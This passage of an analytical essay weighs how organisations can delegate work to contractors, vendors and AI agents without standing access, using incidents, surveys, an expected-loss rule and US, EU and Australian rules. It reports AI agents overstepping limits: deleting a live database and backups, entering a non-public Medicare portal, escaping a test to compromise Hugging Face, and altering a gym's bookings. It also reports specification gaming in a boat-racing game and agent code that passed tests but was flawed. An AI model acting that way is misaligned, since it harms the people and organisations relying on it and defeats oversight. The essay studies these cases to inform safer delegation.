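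It is harder to tell whether ending standing power would have helped, because neither account establishes whether the role was permanent or an engineer had granted it for that job. If it was granted for the job, Kiro could have deleted the environment even without standing power. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, and review by a second person might have. Amazon later made peer review compulsory for access to production systems, the ones customers rely on. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. Users can change that setting, so the default doesn't establish what happened in December.

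### Power in daily use, and power nobody granted

In 1995, Nick Leeson brought down Barings, a British bank about 230 years old. He traded for the bank and also effectively controlled the back office that processed and recorded his trades. He lost money on unauthorised trades and used his control of the records to hide the losses until they were larger than the bank could bear.

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis uses the case to argue that delegation itself wasn't at fault. The official inquiry, he writes, found that managers had failed to understand the work they had delegated, to separate duties, to set up controls and to act on warnings. Unclear reporting lines also meant nobody was plainly responsible for supervising Leeson.

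Revoking Leeson's access every evening would have changed nothing, because his job included both trading and running the back office, and he would have been given access to both again each morning. A system that granted access task by task might have blocked him from settling his own trades, but only if somebody had first written a rule that different people must do the two tasks. That separation of duties would have saved the bank whether or not his access expired.

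In the sixth incident, in June 2026, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without having been granted any access. According to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, it reached files that weren't public, though investigators don't appear to have found that it saw anyone's personal medical information.

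Whoever set the agent its task hadn't given it a login for those files, so there was none to revoke. The agent also wasn't an insider at the Australian agency in any ordinary sense. Better protection on the portal could have stopped it, as could a limit on which sites the agent could contact and what it could do there. Help Net Security mentions a more serious case from July, in which AI agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

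An organisation can therefore cut an agent's permissions to almost nothing and still not know the most the agent could do. A list of permissions is a fair guide to what might go wrong with a contractor who keeps to the job, but it is only a starting point for estimating what might go wrong with an agent that looks for ways round obstacles, as the one at PocketOS did.

### What removal would have prevented

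| Incident | Access involved | What happened and what it cost | Would ending standing power have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | One man's control of both trading and the back office | Unauthorised trades and hidden losses; the bank collapsed | No. He used both powers every working day. Separation of duties was the missing control. |
| Opexus, February 2025 | A dismissed engineer's administrator access | About 96 government databases deleted; some data and information requests lost for good | Yes, for the deletions. No, for the password that a serving engineer had looked up earlier. |
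| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customers' tokens in a vendor's store | Data theft from an unknown number of companies, with over 700 potentially affected | Mostly, if the tokens were narrow and the vendor could not renew them alone. |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | A role with broader permissions than intended | Disruption to one service in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | Unclear. A narrower role or a second person's review would have been more useful. |
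| PocketOS, April 2026 | A long-lived token for a whole hosting account, left in a file | Live database and backups deleted; about 30 hours of disruption, data later recovered | Yes, if the token had expired after its original job. A delay on deletions would also have worked. |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | None granted | An agent opened non-public files; no known loss of personal medical information | No. There was no standing power to remove. |

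Limiting scope would have helped in more of these cases than limiting time. It would have kept Sohaib Akhter out of the complainant's record, made the Drift tokens far less useful to attackers, and protected Cost Explorer and PocketOS's live database. At Barings it would have meant separation of duties. Proposals to end standing power usually narrow scope too, since task-bound access covers only what the task needs, but a firm could adopt only the time limit. Making every login expire after an hour without reducing its powers would have prevented the Opexus deletions but left Kiro's role just as dangerous.

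Hindsight makes all of these remedies look more reliable than they are. Opexus had a procedure for closing accounts but followed it for only one of the two brothers. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, yet its customer still ended up with one that gave access to everything. Organisations would also have to decide how much access each task needs, and some would grant too much because it saved trouble. A scope has to be right at the start, but an expiry time still ends access after everyone has stopped paying attention.

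### How much access organisations leave standing

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell security products. For its 2026 survey, Delinea, which sells access-control tools, asked IT and security leaders how they manage AI tools and agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule or at the next audit. Others rely on employees to disconnect the tools, and a similar arrangement failed at Opexus.

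The 42% figure counts organisations without automatic removal. It doesn't measure how many agents keep their access or how powerful that access is. One of these organisations might have a single agent that can read only harmless information. The remaining 58% aren't necessarily safe either, because a company can have automatic removal and use it for only some of its agents. The survey was also about AI, so it doesn't establish how often contractors' accounts and vendors' tokens stay active after the work ends.

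Even automatic removal may not cut off an agent's access at once. Some organisations in the survey could revoke an agent's credentials immediately but needed longer to end its session, and an agent that is already logged in may be able to carry on until then. A firm that revokes credentials at the end of a task therefore has to make sure the session ends too.

In Delinea's survey, 99.7% of IT and security leaders reported a formal policy on which data AI tools could reach, but only 57% thought their policies were documented and enforced well enough for them to understand what was permitted. About half of the organisations checked an AI's access against the policy in real time. Among employees, 76% admitted they had at some point bypassed the approval process to use AI tools on work systems. These figures are all self-reported, and people seldom exaggerate how often they break the rules, so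 the employee figure may well be too low.

Agents hold some access that nobody chose for them. IT leaders told Delinea that they limit an agent to the permissions of whoever launches it, so the agent also gets any access that person has accumulated over the years.

A company that leaves access in place and relies on catching misuse quickly may catch it too late. In a survey by Trellix, another security vendor, 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees estimated that they take, on average, about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds and Muneeb Akhter less than an hour, so a company with those average times would have noticed either one only after the databases were gone. Monitoring has a better chance against longer incidents such as the Drift thefts, which went on for at least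 ten days, but the thief used genuine tokens, which made the activity harder to spot. In Delinea's survey, fewer than one organisation in five had detected its most recent case of an AI exceeding its intended access while it was happening.

In the same Trellix survey, the companies attributed an average of 43% of their insider incidents to careless or accidental acts by people, 29% to deliberate abuse by people and 28% to AI or other autonomous systems. If these estimates are right, people still cause most of these incidents, but autonomous systems, which hardly figured in such counts a few years ago, already cause nearly as many as deliberate abuse by people.

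That 28% calls for caution because it averages each company's own estimate, so a company with two incidents appears to count as much as one with two hundred. The categories also overlap. PocketOS could record its deleted database under AI, because an agent sent the command, or under carelessness, because someone had left a powerful token in a file. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about this point in the Kiro case. A security chief who shares Amazon's view will report fewer AI incidents than one who agrees with the newspaper's sources, even if the same things go wrong at both companies.

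Of the 600 companies, 587 reported at least one insider incident, and 95% linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to one in the past 12 months. Rates this high suggest a broad definition of "incident". Help Net Security points out that the 95% covers any link at all, so it doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

Of the 404 malicious incidents reported to the Australian privacy regulator in the second half of 2024, 27 (6.7%) involved a rogue employee or other insider, according to Information Age. That figure excludes mistakes and unreported breaches, and it predates most companies' use of agents. It can't be compared directly with Trellix's percentages, which are shares of insider incidents only. But it suggests that most of what security chiefs call insider incidents are never reported to a regulator as breaches.

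None of these surveys measures how much work the agents did, so a firm choosing between a bookkeeper and an agent for its invoices can't use Trellix's 28% to judge which is safer. If agents handled half of a company's sensitive tasks and caused 28% of its insider incidents, they would be safer per task than the staff, but if they handled only a twentieth of those tasks, they would be far more dangerous.

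## How does the risk limit what an organisation can hand over?

Delegating a task brings an organisation some benefit each year, usually money or staff time, and exposes it to a possible loss. A simple rule compares the two. Delegate the task if

$$V - C > p \times R$$

where V is what delegating the task is worth per year, C is the yearly cost of the controls, p is the yearly chance of a serious failure through misuse, mistake or capture, and R is the delegate's reach. The right-hand side is the expected loss, which is what such failures would cost per year on average over a very long time.

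To apply the rule to the invoice job, suppose an AI agent would save the firm $200,000 a year after the cost of controls. It would have standing authority over $5 million and a 5% chance of a serious failure each year. The expected annual loss is 5% of $5 million, or $250,000. That is more than the saving, so the firm should refuse, even if the agent matches invoices better than anyone on the staff.

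A more skilful agent wouldn't change the answer. Suppose honest mistakes account for half a percentage point of the 5%, and misuse and stolen credentials for the rest. An agent that never made a mistake would still carry an expected loss of $225,000. A task can therefore be too risky to delegate because of the reach it requires, even if the delegate could do it perfectly. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, similarly argues that neither the ability to do something nor permission to use the systems involved is enough to justify letting an agent do it.

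The rule is cautious because it treats every serious failure as the worst possible one. If a typical failure cost $1 million, the expected loss would be only $50,000 and the firm should accept. But few firms know what a typical failure costs, and an agent that can make hundreds of payments before anyone reacts could cause a loss close to the worst case.

The calculation also assumes that the firm runs no comparable risk today, perhaps because two employees divide the work and neither can make a payment alone. If one clerk already controls the whole $5 million, with a 2% yearly chance of serious failure, the firm's expected loss is $100,000 a year. Replacing the clerk with the agent would add $150,000 to that loss, which is less than the saving, so the firm should accept.

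Even that comparison is too simple if the agent meets different problems from the clerk. Forged invoices with hidden instructions are a danger to an agent but not to a clerk, so the firm can't compare the two just by giving them the same stack of old invoices. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) allows for such differences in its test for delegation, and concludes that it can be rational to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent that does well enough on the problems it is likely to face.

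Controls can cost as much as delegation saves. If the firm pays someone $80,000 a year to check the agent's payments, the saving falls to $120,000, and delegation is worthwhile only if the checker cuts the expected loss by more than half. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that monitoring an AI agent on high-consequence tasks may cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper.

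The firm could also check only some of the agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the cost per action:

$$T(a) = c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is 1.5 and h is 0.3c, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. That share falls to 8% if h rises to 0.8c, and to zero once h exceeds c. The formula is a conceptual model that nobody has fitted to data. It also assumes that review removes all the harm, which is optimistic.

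### A loss the firm can't survive

Expected loss is a poor guide when a single failure would bankrupt the firm. Suppose better security reduces the chance of failure to 1% a year. The expected loss is then $50,000 a year, well below the $200,000 saving. But if the firm has only $2 million in reserve, one failure could bankrupt it, and it would lose the savings from later years. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is about 18%, which many owners would refuse to accept.

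The rule therefore needs a second condition, which limits the reach to a loss the firm could survive. A large bank might sensibly give an agent authority over $5 million when a small wholesaler shouldn't, even if the agent and the task are the same. Whatever Barings saved by letting Leeson run both trading and the back office could not have made up for the bank's collapse.

With insurance, a firm could pay a yearly premium instead of bearing a loss it wouldn't survive, and it would add that premium to the cost of controls. But the insurer would also need some idea of how likely a failure is.

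### Why reversible work goes first

If a firm can undo an error, it loses only the cost of the correction and of any harm done in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to delegate the reversible parts of a job first. For example, an agent could match invoices, draft ledger entries and prepare payments while a manager releases the money.

Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish drafting an email from sending it, and they want stricter limits on authority for tasks like deleting a database or executing a trade. Spinellis would delegate work that is bounded, observable and reversible, but not final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions.

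The ability to reverse an error helps only if somebody notices it. A firm can correct a wrong ledger entry in a minute, but if nobody finds it until the annual audit, managers may have based a year of decisions on it.

People currently use agents in ways that roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 cases of Claude models using a tool for business customers and developers. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. However, Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

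The low percentage is also limited reassurance, because a single irreversible action can do serious harm. If an agent reads 20 documents and then makes one payment, fewer than 5% of its actions are irreversible, but that payment could empty the account.

### When nobody knows the chance of failure

The 5% in the invoice example is invented, and a real firm would struggle to find a better figure. A clean record helps less than one might expect, because a delegate with a 5% chance of serious failure each year has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. No firm has ten years' experience with any current AI model.

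Ordinary automation was easier to judge than AI agents are. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) argues that older programs were given access to important systems because they behaved predictably, whereas an AI agent may act differently on identical inputs. An update to the model can also change how the agent behaves.

The chance of failure can also change even if the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested and authorised on certain assumptions about the market. A severe disruption then makes those assumptions false, while the agent still runs the same model with the same tools. Shajari's proposed system would then reduce the agent's authority, perhaps by lowering its trading limits or requiring a person to approve each trade.

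Organisations can't estimate the chance that something will go wrong, so they decide what to delegate by type of task. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that people tend not to delegate very high-stakes tasks, because the consequences are severe and agents are unreliable. Some responsibilities also stay with the organisation by law, however it assesses the risk.

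*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people should decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review and which nobody may delegate, and that the agent should have no part in those decisions. For example, an agent that defends a network might be allowed to contain an attack temporarily but need an operator's confirmation before making a lasting change to security policy.

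Risk categories don't require somebody to approve every action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules. It proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an agent may take without asking. The system must establish that an action meets the rules, with greater certainty for actions that have more severe consequences. A firm might require 90% certainty that an invoice is in order before its agent files it, but 99.9% before the agent pays it.

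These percentages are easier to check than the yearly chance of disaster, because the firm can test the agent on thousands of past invoices. They are still unreliable against a forger, who tries to make a fake invoice look valid.

A rule against delegating a whole category of task treats small and large risks alike. A ban on delegating payments, for example, covers a $40 stationery bill as well as a $400,000 shipment. Such a ban may still be better than a precise calculation based on a guess.

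### Why a contract doesn't remove the limit

A firm can try to solve the problem with a contract that requires the delegate to be careful and to pay for any damage, but nobody can write down everything that being careful involves. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines what happens when a government hires a contractor under such an incomplete contract.

In their model, whoever runs a public service can put effort into cutting its costs or improving its quality. Cutting costs usually lowers quality somewhat, but not in a way that breaks the contract. Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs, measured in dollars, c(e) the saving and b(e) the damage to quality. The best amount of effort for society satisfies

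$$c'(e) - b'(e) = 1$$

which means that the last dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar after subtracting the damage it does. A contractor keeps the saving and doesn't bear the damage, so it carries on until

$$c'(e) = 1$$

and cuts too much. For example, suppose $60 of effort would save $100 and do $70 of damage. The contractor comes out $40 ahead and society $30 behind.

A government employee in the same job, by contrast, needs permission for any change and gets only part of the benefit, so they put too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. The contractor has at least as strong a reason to improve quality as the employee, because it can negotiate a higher price for improvements. The model therefore predicts that contractors will always be cheaper, but their work may be better or worse.

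The paper applies this to American prisons. Private prisons were about 10% cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. Contracts could specify a lot by drawing on the American Correctional Association's 463 standards, which covered details such as the number of meals and the calories in them. But the standard on physical force allowed it only as a last resort, in cases such as "justifiable self-defense". A guard has to judge what that means in the middle of a fight, and the contracts did little to ensure that guards had good judgement.

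A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. At a detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified the types of workers the operator, ESMOR, had to hire, but ESMOR met this requirement while hiring former warehouse guards. It also broke the contract's training requirements, and the government did little to enforce them. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

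Hart and colleagues admit there was no systematic evidence on quality. Tennessee's own evaluation rated all three prisons highly and warned that the prisons might have reported injuries differently. The cases illustrate how the incentive can work but don't establish how often it does harm.

The paper still supports some outsourcing. It favours private rubbish collection, because cutting costs does little damage there, and private weapons manufacture, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and test whether it does. By the same reasoning, a firm can safely outsource a task if it can check the result and the delegate can't do much damage along the way.

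### Vendors keep the savings, but agents don't

The argument also applies to vendors. A software company that spends less on protecting its customers' tokens keeps the savings, while the customers bear most of the loss if someone steals the tokens. A contract can require a written security policy, as the prison standards required written rules, but a policy doesn't guarantee good security.

Competition would help if customers could judge the quality of what they're buying. Hart and colleagues expect it to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. A vendor's customers are more like the patients, because they can't see how the vendor stores their tokens.

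A promise to pay for damage is worth only as much as the delegate can afford. A freelance bookkeeper is unlikely to have $5 million, and a theft like the one at Salesloft Drift could bring claims from hundreds of customers at once. Gabison and Xian add that AI providers may not want to accept any liability, because they can't anticipate how customers will use their agents.

Hart and colleagues also point out that a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but would have to wait for a private army to break its contract, which might be too late. A firm that controls a vendor's access can likewise switch off that access on suspicion alone. If the vendor holds the keys and can renew them itself, the firm may have to wait for a breach of contract.

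The argument about profit fails for an AI agent, because the agent doesn't keep the money it saves by doing a careless job. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls this a "seemingly critical difference", because a human delegate has their own interests, while an AI's designer sets its goal.

The word "seemingly" matters because designers, like people who draft contracts, can't write down everything they want. The paper mentions a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points, and the system circled the targets collecting points instead of finishing the race. The system gained nothing from this in any ordinary sense, but the result was much like that of a contractor who keeps to the letter of a contract. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) expects highly capable agents to achieve measurable goals at the expense of ones that can't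 be measured.

In a more recent example, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, asked four open-source software maintainers to review code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed automated tests. According to The Decoder, they reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed. The tests covered only the requirements that somebody had managed to specify, and the maintainers judged the rest. The panel was small, and rejected code isn't necessarily dangerous, but a firm that judged an agent only by such tests would overrate its work.

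The usual financial remedy doesn't work on an AI agent either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a case in which a principal can fully align a delegate's interests with its own by selling the delegate the project, so that the delegate gains or loses from every decision. The delegate must be able to afford the project and be willing to bear the risk. Few bookkeepers could meet those conditions, and an AI agent has no money to lose.

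The company that supplies the agent does keep a profit, so the argument about contractors applies to it. It might, for instance, switch to a cheaper model without telling its customers. Spinellis warns that firms that depend on outside models are exposed to unannounced changes in how those models behave.

### Organisations that never do the sum

One objection is that people grant access because it is convenient, and hardly anyone multiplies probability by reach first. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) treats users' tendency to grant broad permissions as one of the problems a good system has to solve. In Anthropic's data, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

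That increase isn't necessarily careless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them may have been watching it instead of approving each step. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. That would fit the idea that something other than the models' skill limits delegation, but Anthropic sells the models, and it mainly measured autonomy indirectly, by how long the agent works before stopping.

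The objection is right about how organisations behave, but it doesn't refute the rule, which is a guide to what is prudent. A firm that has never calculated its expected loss is still exposed to it. The objection does undermine any claim that risk is always what limits delegation. Risk may do little to limit delegation in a careless organisation, whose problem is that it has already delegated too much.

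Employees also tend to choose convenience because granting broad access saves them an afternoon of setting up a narrower role, while the firm bears the risk. Their incentive is much like that of the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, although the employees may mean no harm.

Experience may not correct the habit. With a 5% yearly chance of serious failure, the firm with the invoice agent would expect to be $200,000 better off in 19 years out of 20, and in each of those years the manager's decision to grant the access would seem good.

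## Which responsibilities do law and official guidance keep back?

Laws and regulators reserve some work for officials, managers or employees, however skilled the delegate, so an organisation may be unable to hand over a task even if it passes the test of expected gain and loss. Whether removing standing power could allow that work to be delegated depends on why the limit exists.

### Work that US agencies can't contract out

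Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's rulebook for purchasing, bars agencies from using contracts for "inherently governmental functions". By statute, these are functions so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. This definition gives little help in deciding which functions qualify, so in 2011 the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued Policy Letter 11-01, which contains two tests.

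One test is the nature of the work. A contractor can't exercise a power that only a government has, such as arresting people or sentencing them to prison. The other test is discretion. A contractor can't make a decision that commits the government to one course of action when others were open, unless existing rules set a range of acceptable choices and officials either give final approval or regularly review the contractor's decisions.

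The current text, which the FAR Council published as part of its *FAR Overhaul*, gives 20 examples of inherently governmental functions. They include commanding military forces, choosing whom the government hires and controlling treasury accounts.

If a federal agency wanted to hand over the invoice job, a contractor could examine the invoices, because the list exempts routine examination. Officials would still have to decide whether to accept the goods and whether the costs were reasonable, and they would have to control the payment. A cautious private firm might divide the job in much the same way.

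The list has exceptions. Congress can authorise contractors to handle public money, as it has done for private debt collectors. An agency can also let a contractor buy supplies or sell government property at prices within a range the agency sets. A contractor that may pay between $20 and $25 for a box of paper has some choice, but too little to do the government much harm.

Policy Letter 11-01 separately lists work that is "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Contractors can generally do this work, but it may become inherently governmental depending on how the contractor or the agency handles it. The list includes helping to develop regulations, helping with responses to freedom-of-information requests, and detaining prisoners, where Hart and colleagues found that contracts did little to ensure good judgement. Agencies must give special consideration to using their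 own employees for such work. If they hire a contractor anyway, they must limit its discretion, assign enough qualified staff to oversee it and guard against conflicts of interest.

Before inviting bids, an agency must also determine in writing that the contract includes no inherently governmental function. The assessment focuses on how much the contract would restrict officials' discretion, responsibility and accountability. For example, if a contractor drafts a 600-page regulation and the agency's only expert on the subject has left, an official can still refuse to sign it but has no good way to judge whether they should.

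The 2025 rewrite of the regulation changed little of this, keeping the ban and all 20 examples, mostly in plainer words. The FAR Council released the new Part 7 on 15 August that year, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24, and 44*. The codified version, *Subpart 7.5* (2026), still had the older wording in March 2026. But *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten text through official deviations from the code.

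In June 2026 the Council proposed to make the overhaul permanent and to move the rules on inherently governmental functions to Part 37, which covers service contracts, so the section may soon have a new number. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers a second batch of proposals, which followed in September.

These rules mainly restrict who makes decisions, and do much less to restrict who has access. Only an official can approve the release of government documents when that takes judgement, but an Opexus engineer could delete agencies' records simply because the company stored them. The regulation does cover access to some extent, since its borderline list includes work that might let a contractor see confidential business information. However, an agency can comply fully with subpart 7.5 and still give a contractor the power to destroy the records officials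 use to make decisions.

### Banks remain responsible for their vendors

Financial regulators instead let a bank outsource even computer systems that it couldn't operate without, but they hold the bank responsible for what happens.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under DORA, a bank that buys computing services from a vendor remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. It must also allow only the access to its systems and data that legitimate and approved work requires, which is close to least privilege.

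DORA is stricter about vendors that support critical or important functions. The contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor. If an inspection would affect the vendor's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The bank also needs a documented and tested plan for leaving the vendor, and the contract must require the vendor to keep the service running during a transition period.

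The US equivalent is *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It starts from the same principle, that using a vendor doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. It advises a bank to let vendors use the bank's information only as the contracted work requires, and to negotiate a right to audit. When the relationship ends, the bank should deal with any remaining system connections and access, and with moving the work elsewhere. Unlike DORA, the guidance doesn't have the force of law. It recommends more oversight for riskier relationships.

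A right to audit partly solves the problem that customers can't see how well a vendor protects them. A Salesloft customer with this right, for example, could have examined how the company stored its tokens before anyone stole them. The customer might still not have noticed anything wrong, and a small firm is unlikely to have the staff to carry out an audit or the bargaining power to demand one.

The exit rules address the danger of depending on a vendor that the organisation can't readily replace. A bank may be able to switch off a vendor's access in a second but not dare to, because its customers' payments would stop. The vendor then has leverage over the bank, even if its access keys expire after five minutes. To revoke a delegate's power in practice, an organisation needs another way to get the work done.

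### Official advice on AI agents

No comparable body of law covers AI agents as such. The closest equivalent is the joint guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries released in May 2026. It is advice, so a firm doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. An agent can have too much access even without an attacker, because someone configured a permission wrongly, granted it too broadly or let the agent inherit it from another role. In their examples, a calendar bot can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant can write to any inbox.

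Their fictional procurement agent, which an attacker exploited to approve payments, also gained influence after the company deployed it, as other agents came to rely on its output and trust its actions. Nobody had to change a permission for this to happen, so even a yearly review of permissions could have missed it.

The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The advice on access affects how a firm sets up an agent, but the advice on tasks would keep some work away from agents however narrow their access. An invoice agent could probably sort the mailbox and match invoices with orders, but it would be hard to describe sending out the firm's money as low-risk.

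In the same document, though, the agencies also explain how to control agents that do riskier things. They say a person should approve any high-impact action in advance, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait for a person's approval. The agencies suggest that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a person approve it as well when the stakes are high.

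Some of these controls make sense even for an agent with a low-risk job, because it might stray into something more dangerous. But a firm that strictly followed the advice about low-risk tasks would have little need for a procedure to approve high-stakes actions. The agencies seem to expect that many organisations won't follow it strictly, and they acknowledge that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. CISA's announcement of the guidance repeats the advice about broad access but omits the advice about low-risk tasks. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice on using agents in cyber defence, which is not a low-risk task, and recommended live monitoring and a way to halt the agents.

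The limit on tasks also looks temporary. The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's access and independence in stages. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse errors over efficiency.

They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all. If a supplier sends the firm 200 small invoices a month, the firm could ask for one monthly invoice instead, which would save much of the labour without giving anyone new access.

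A broader group has since endorsed narrow access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at competing American and Chinese AI companies. In its companion report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, beginning with least privilege and ending with human oversight. The order roughly follows the steps from an agent's design to its operation, so least privilege isn't necessarily the most important.

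Computer scientists have recommended least privilege since the 1970s, so agreement on it is not very surprising. The agreement is still useful because a vendor would now find it hard to argue that limiting an agent's access is an unusual demand. But least privilege determines only how much access a task justifies, and a firm can apply it perfectly to a task it shouldn't have given to an agent. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity.

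### Decisions that software can't make alone

Some newer laws restrict delegation to software because the decisions affect people outside the arrangement. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. AI can still contribute, but a person has to take part in the decision.

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions and imposes a different duty. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system need to understand its limits and be able to disregard or override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In general, the duty doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so an employer could comply and still leave many decisions to the system.

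*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't define an agent. How the Act treats an agent depends on where it is used, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one that checks invoices against purchase orders and triggers payments is not, unless it also judges people's creditworthiness.

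Ranking the agents by financial risk would almost reverse this order. The payment agent could bankrupt the firm, but the oversight duty doesn't cover it. The recruitment agent may be unable to spend any money, but it can deprive people of a job, perhaps for a bad reason that they never discover.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Limiting the agent's access wouldn't solve this, because an agent that can read only one folder of applications could still gradually change how it ranks them.

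The Act's oversight duty was due to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, the EU's general data protection law still restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

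### Loss, accountability and protection

Some of these limits guard the organisation against loss, some keep a person answerable for what happens, and some protect the people a decision affects. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a delegate that has only the access it needs for one task, loses that access when the task ends, and can do little damage during the task. A limit that still makes sense for that delegate must serve a purpose other than preventing loss.

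If an agent could send only one approved amount to one approved supplier, paying an invoice would be much closer to low-risk. With limits that narrow, the advice to keep agents away from risky tasks would matter much less, as would rules that restrict a vendor's access to a bank's systems.

It makes sense to hold a bank responsible for its vendors, however briefly they have access, because a customer whose payment has vanished needs someone who has to put it right, and a supervisor needs someone to question. Who should pay for an AI agent's mistakes is a separate legal question. It also matters that officials make government policy decisions, even if a contractor would decide just as well, because voters can remove the politicians who direct an agency but not its contractors.

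Temporary access can help a little with accountability, because each grant can leave a record of who approved it, so an investigator could find the right person to question. But the record wouldn't show that this person understood the decision or had time to consider it. Subpart 7.5 addresses this concern by directing agencies to assess whether officials keep their discretion.

Limits that protect the people affected by a decision depend even less on what access a program has. A program that decides whom to dismiss may need only permission to read staff records. If the employer acts on its output automatically, giving the program a login that expires quickly does not protect the workers who lose their jobs.

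The harm can come from a task that looks trivial to whoever delegates it. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about a gym member's AI assistant. To book classes earlier than the rules allowed, the assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal. Booking a class posed little risk to the user, who would surely have called it a low-risk task.

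Many limits serve more than one purpose. The ban on contractors paying out public money guards against theft and keeps officials answerable for how they spend taxes. An agency could reduce the risk of theft by restricting a contractor to approved payments, but it would still need authority from Congress to let the contractor make them.

Removing standing power therefore lets an organisation delegate more work only where fear of loss was the sole obstacle. That is largely true of a private firm's invoices, since none of these laws forbids the firm to let an agent pay its suppliers, but it is not true of hiring and firing.

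The six agencies' guidance recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, but still advises organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks. The agencies evidently don't believe that expiring credentials limit losses enough, for now, to make riskier tasks safe to delegate.

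## How can work be handed over without standing power?

An organisation that wants a delegate to work without keeping power needs credentials that expire. It must also decide who may request access, how much each grant covers, and what happens if someone withdraws access halfway through the job.

Suppose the firm's AI agent has 30 supplier invoices to pay one Friday, for $48,000 in total. It deals with an access broker, a system that holds the keys, checks each request against rules and lends access for a task. The run could go like this:

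1. The agent starts up with its own identity. It can ask for access but can't yet read an invoice or send money.
2. The broker lends it read access to the invoice mailbox, orders and delivery records. The agent matches the documents and asks to pay the 30 invoices.
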